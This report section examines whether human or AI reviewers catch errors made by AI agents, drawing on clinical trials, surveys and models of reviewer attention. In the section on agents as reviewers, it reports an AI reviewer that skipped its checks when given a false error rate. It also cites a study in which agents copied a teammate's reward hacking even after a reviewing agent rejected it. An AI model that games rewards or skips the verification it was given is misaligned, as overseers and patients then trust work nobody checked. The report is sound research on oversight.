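Citations can make wrong answers more convincing. In the test on the mouth cancer guideline, retrieval raised the share of citations grounded in the guideline from zero to between 51% and 89%, depending on the model. With the weakest model, about half of the citations still lacked support. When Vollmer and colleagues removed the citations and asked experts to guess which answers had used the guideline, the experts were right 98.5% of the time. The experts also scored one guideline-based system again in that round, and its average rose from 3.80 to 4.78 out of 5, which Vollmer and colleagues consider consistent with bias from the experts' expectations.

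A real citation can also mislead, for example if the cited page is about patients with healthy kidneys and this patient's kidneys are failing. How the agent presents its evidence affects whether a doctor notices such problems. A doctor who reads "kidney function normal, source: health record" probably won't check further. If the agent shows the test result with its date, the doctor can see that the last test was 14 months ago.

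## Whether review by people or other agents makes up for errors

If an agent makes too many mistakes to work alone, the usual remedy is to have somebody check its work, as doctors did in the first phase of Utah's pilot. The argument that review makes up for an agent's errors has four premises:

1. The reviewer sees the error, or at least the evidence that would expose it.
2. The reviewer has enough time and information to recognise it as an error.
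3. The reviewer is willing to overrule the agent.
4. The reviewer errs independently of the agent, so the cases the agent gets wrong are no harder for the reviewer than any others.

If an agent errs in a share $e$ of cases and the reviewer catches a share $c$ of its errors, the share of cases that are still wrong after review is

$$e(1-c)$$

If the agent makes mistakes in 50 of 1,000 renewals (5%) and the reviewer catches 60% of them, 20 renewals (2%) stay wrong. Even a 60% catch rate takes a fairly good reviewer. A reviewer catches about 60% of errors ($0.8\times0.83\times0.9$) if they see the evidence for 80% of them, recognise 83% of those and overrule the agent on 90% of the ones they recognise. Review can also add errors. If the reviewer wrongly changes 1% of the 950 correct renewals, the final error rate rises to about 3%.

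### Errors that are hard to see

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent. The agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without any obvious failure. Participants were often highly confident while missing these silent defects. They ran generic checks that couldn't expose the defects, or saw evidence of them and misread it. An analyst would make the same mistake by checking only that a spreadsheet adds up when the agent took its figures from last year's filing.

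Better displays of an agent's work may not make review much more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that people missed small but important errors when they read a log of an agent's steps. The researchers then built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A company that measured only its reviewers' speed and confidence would probably overestimate how much the interface helped.

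Reviewers also run out of time, especially in science, where Ferreira da Silva and colleagues consider verification the bottleneck. If an agent reports 100 findings a week and a scientist needs two hours to check each one, the scientist can check only 20 in a 40-hour week. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues add that newer models write so fluently that unsupported results have become harder to detect. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify.

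Review can work very well when the reviewer already knows the right answer. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who remembers the consultation can spot a wrong word without looking anything up. Omissions, such as a question that the renewal agent never asked, are harder to catch because the doctor has to notice what is missing.

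### When errors become rare

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) discusses this effect in people who label images, such as images of blood cells. The effect can cancel out an improvement in the agent. Suppose the agent's error rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, and reviewers, who now see half as many errors, catch 20% of them instead of 60%. The error rate after review stays at 2%.

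Attention may fall even if reviewers are perfectly rational. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who weighs the time spent checking against the cost of a missed error. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within $V$ minutes is $1-e^{-V/\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the average time it takes to find. An error takes $R$ minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and costs $L$ minutes of work later if not. The reviewer should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute on average. That happens when the chance that the draft contains an error the reviewer hasn't found has fallen to

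$$q^\dagger=\frac{\kappa}{L-R}$$

The agent's error rate $q$ doesn't appear in this formula. It affects only how long the reviewer takes to reach the stopping point $q^\dagger$, and that time is $V=\kappa\ln(q/q^\dagger)$ minutes. With Lijo's example values of $\kappa=5$, $R=10$ and $L=600$, the stopping point is 0.85%.

| Agent's error rate | Best checking time per draft | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|
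| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

In this model, a better agent saves time but doesn't make the final work more accurate until its error rate falls below 0.85%, when review stops being worthwhile. The exact result depends on the formula for finding errors, but Lijo shows that, whatever the formula, trusting the agent too much never makes a reviewer check more or miss fewer errors. If the true error rate is 10% and the reviewer believes it is 1%, the reviewer spends 50 seconds on each draft and misses errors in 8.5% of them.

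Under the model, how long reviewers check also depends on how much the consequences of a missed error matter to them. Poisoning a patient is far worse than losing ten hours of work, so a doctor who fully weighed that harm would check for much longer, but being paid per signature gives a doctor a reason to check less.

A clinic can keep its reviewers alert by planting known errors among the real cases, so that the reviewers see errors more often than the agent makes them. The clinic can then also measure what share of the planted errors its reviewers catch, instead of guessing their catch rate. The planted errors must resemble the agent's real ones, and the clinic must remove them before they reach a pharmacy.

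### Deferring to wrong advice

A careful reviewer may still accept an agent's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the cases.

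Doctors given error-free advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed advice. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 84.9% and 73.3%, respectively. These averages include the three cases in which both groups got good advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the doctors given flawed advice were right in only about 62% of the cases with errors. Some of them probably never saw the errors, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the model. Doctors who did see the errors may have been right in about 50% of those cases.

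Half of the advice in the trial was wrong, far more than a clinic would tolerate. The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether doctors with bad advice did worse than they would have alone. But it does show that doctors can defer to AI even when they have taken a course on its weaknesses and are free to ignore its advice.

Doctors also miss errors in routine paperwork. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, including four with planted errors. According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately, a catch rate of 25% to 35%. If reviewers caught 30% of errors, an agent that errs in 5% of cases would still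 have a final error rate of 3.5%.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

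Evidence from real hospitals is more reassuring. In the trial of the PreA chatbot in China, Tao and colleagues tested whether software could distinguish notes by doctors who had received the chatbot's report from notes by doctors who hadn't. It did little better than chance, so the doctors don't seem to have copied the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the test looks for a general change in the notes, so it would probably not detect doctors following the chatbot in the few cases where it was wrong.

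### Good and bad advice in Kenya

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined how clinicians treating real patients handled advice from an earlier version of the system in the Kenyan randomised trial. Between July and September 2024, clinicians at the same 16 clinics could press a button to send their notes to GPT-4o and get advice on diagnosis and treatment. A panel of Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 of these consultations and compared the notes from before and after the advice.

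| Finding | Consultations | Share of all 1,469 |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician's first notes contained a risk to the patient | 547 | 37% |
| The advice led the clinician to remove or reduce that risk | 118 | 8.0% |
| The model gave harmful advice | 115 | 7.8% |
| Harmful advice reached the final notes | 67 | 4.6% |
| The advice led to no change in the notes | 917 | 62% |

The paper's abstract describes the risk as fully mitigated in all 118 consultations, but its results section reports full mitigation in 67 and partial mitigation in 51. Clinicians fully adopted the harmful advice in 25 consultations and partly adopted it in 42.

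The clinicians reviewing the model's advice stopped 48 of 115 harmful pieces (42%). In 362 consultations, they kept a risky plan despite helpful guidance from the model about the risk. Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice, whereas deciding by coin toss would have led them to follow about half of each.

The comparison probably overstates how gullible the clinicians were. When the researchers re-examined the harmful advice they had rated as a major concern, they found that much of it was a matter of judgment. In most of these cases, the model had failed to object to something, such as a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who kept that treatment was counted as having adopted harmful advice, but a clinician had to change the plan to benefit from good advice. Clinicians sticking to their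 first idea may therefore explain much of the uneven uptake, which is consistent with the plan not changing in 62% of consultations.

This explanation puts less blame on the clinicians, but it doesn't make review look any more reliable. If the model approves a clinician's mistake and the clinician takes the approval as confirmation, neither has checked the other. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice, and the model's advice reduced a risk in nearly twice as many consultations as those in which harmful advice entered the notes. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show what the clinicians would have done without the model.

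### Shared blind spots

Even a reviewer whom the agent doesn't influence may fail on the same cases, simply because some cases are harder than others. Suppose an agent and a doctor each make mistakes in 1% of easy cases and 41% of hard ones, and one case in ten is hard. Each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in $0.05\times0.05$, or 0.25%, of cases. But the errors cluster in the hard cases, so both are wrong in

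$$0.9\times0.01^2+0.1\times0.41^2\approx1.7\%$$

of cases, almost seven times as many. Adding reviewers has the same problem. With an agent that errs in 5% of cases, two independent reviewers who each catch 60% of errors would leave 0.8% of cases wrong. If the second misses 80% of what the first missed, 1.6% stay wrong. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* warns that the prevalence effect can cause this, because people who all see few errors become biased in the same direction.

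Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured how often doctors and an AI assistant make the same mistake. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were deliberately hard to diagnose. The assistant ran during every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some of them.

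When the assistant was wrong, 38.8% of the doctors who couldn't see its suggestions gave the same wrong diagnosis first, compared with 55.8% of those who could, though the difference was not statistically significant. A hospital that treats agreement between a doctor and an agent as confirmation would therefore have accepted a large share of the assistant's errors on these cases, even if its doctors hadn't seen the suggestions.

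The assistant was still useful overall. The doctor's first three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. A hospital could try to keep this benefit and reduce the assistant's influence on doctors by asking them to record their own diagnosis before they see the assistant's. That would take more of their time, and it wouldn't remove errors that the doctor and the assistant make independently.

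### Escalating some cases instead of reviewing all of them

If an agent passes only its doubtful cases to people, they can spend longer on each one. How well this works depends on discrimination, which is how well the agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong, and a clinic sends a doctor the 200 cases where the agent's confidence is below 80%. The doctor has five times as long for each case as when reviewing all 1,000, so suppose they correct 90% of the errors they receive.

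| Discrimination | Errors among the 200 escalated cases | Errors among the 800 others | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (0.82) | 40 | 10 | 14 |
| Weak (0.66) | 25 | 25 | 27 or 28 |
| None (0.50) | 10 | 40 | 41 |

These scores assume that the clinic knows only whether confidence was above or below the threshold. A doctor who reviews all 1,000 cases and catches 60% of the errors misses 20. Escalation takes a fifth as many reviews and leaves fewer errors than this if confidence discriminates well, but twice as many if confidence doesn't discriminate at all. The two methods leave the same number of errors when two-thirds of the errors are in the escalated cases. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' own confidence often discriminates poorly, so a clinic may need a fixed rule or a separate judge to choose which cases to escalate.

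Good discrimination also counteracts the prevalence effect. One in five escalated cases contains an error, compared with one in 20 overall, so the doctor has more reason to stay alert. The remaining danger is the ten confident errors, which nobody reviews. Lowering the confidence threshold would let more errors through unreviewed, while raising it would send more correct cases to the doctor.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 16 agent systems escalate cases to human reviewers, using 750 clinical audits. In one audit, the agent had to decide from a patient's record whether the kidneys had been injured within 48 hours of a CT scan. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of the audits and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach a target of 76% with human help, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, and Sonnet 5 needed them to review 29.6%. A hospital choosing on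 accuracy alone would slightly favour GPT-5.4, even though its staff would have to review about a third more cases.

The target was modest, and the result depends on how the researchers modeled human review. Escalating the hardest cases to people can't make a service reliable if those people often get them wrong.

### How organisations limit their agents

Companies that use agents mostly don't rely on a reviewer to catch everything. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the developers of 86 agents in production or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Among those who answered the question, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Errors have little chance to accumulate over so few steps, and the reviewer has less to read.

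Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 had their agents follow a sequence of tasks that people had laid out in advance. One agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Other agents can read a company's live systems but can't change them. Some make changes only in an isolated copy, where fixed rules check the result, and some need a person's approval at critical steps. A reviewer will probably miss some errors, and these limits reduce the harm from those errors.

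About three-quarters of the respondents relied on people to evaluate their agents' work. Half also used a language model as a judge, though only 31 answered this question. The interviewed teams that used such judges always combined them with human review. The judge rates its confidence in each response, and experts check the responses with low ratings and a random sample of the rest. In the clinic with good discrimination, a random sample is the only way to find any of the ten confident errors. A 5% sample of the 800 cases would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one.

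The survey describes what organisations do but doesn't measure how many errors their reviewers catch. Most respondents came from the researchers' own networks and events, and the teams described the agents of 2025. Companies may have loosened these limits since then, because agents can now work for days at a time. But they may have good reason to keep them, since the insurance team learned of its agent's mistakes only through lost money or delayed approvals.

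### Agents as reviewers

A second agent can check every case without getting tired, and it costs much less than a doctor's time. Lijo tested one on short briefs that gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up figures in the companies' filings, and nine lookups were enough to check a whole brief. Its instructions counted each lookup as a loss of 3 minutes and each error that reached the client as a loss of 10 hours. The researcher planted a wrong figure in 30% of the drafts.

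When the instructions gave the drafter's true error rate, no wrong figure reached the client. When they falsely put the rate at 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The false rate caused the failure, because skipping the check would have been correct if the rate had been 3%. Nine lookups take 27 minutes, while a 3% chance of losing ten hours is an expected loss of 18 minutes. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer's output called the 3% figure unverified, but the reviewer still checked nothing.

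A simple fix for this kind of task is to have the harness run all nine lookups every time, rather than let the model decide whether to check. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure. This works because the filings contain the right answer. A second agent that reads a renewal transcript has no such source to check against.

A reviewing agent is also likely to miss the same errors as the agent it reviews, particularly if both run on the same model, as Claude's repeated coding errors on the Moorfields data suggest. If a reviewing agent therefore misses 80% of the first agent's errors, an error rate of 5% falls only to 4%. A model from another developer probably shares fewer faults, but a hospital would have to measure how many. Bad behaviour can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid,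 2026) reports that agents copied a teammate's cheating even after a reviewing agent had rejected it.

When the first agent is good enough, a second one may only add cost. Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheaper model that drafted Lijo's briefs, made no mistakes in 140 briefs without planted errors. In a comparison on 20 sets of filings, having Haiku write the brief and Sonnet review it cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write it alone, and the reviewer found nothing to correct. By the rule of three, 140 clean briefs put the error rate below about 2.1%. At the stated prices, a full check is worth its cost only if the error rate is above 4.5%, so a firm could have skipped the review. But it would first have needed someone to check those 140 briefs against the filings.
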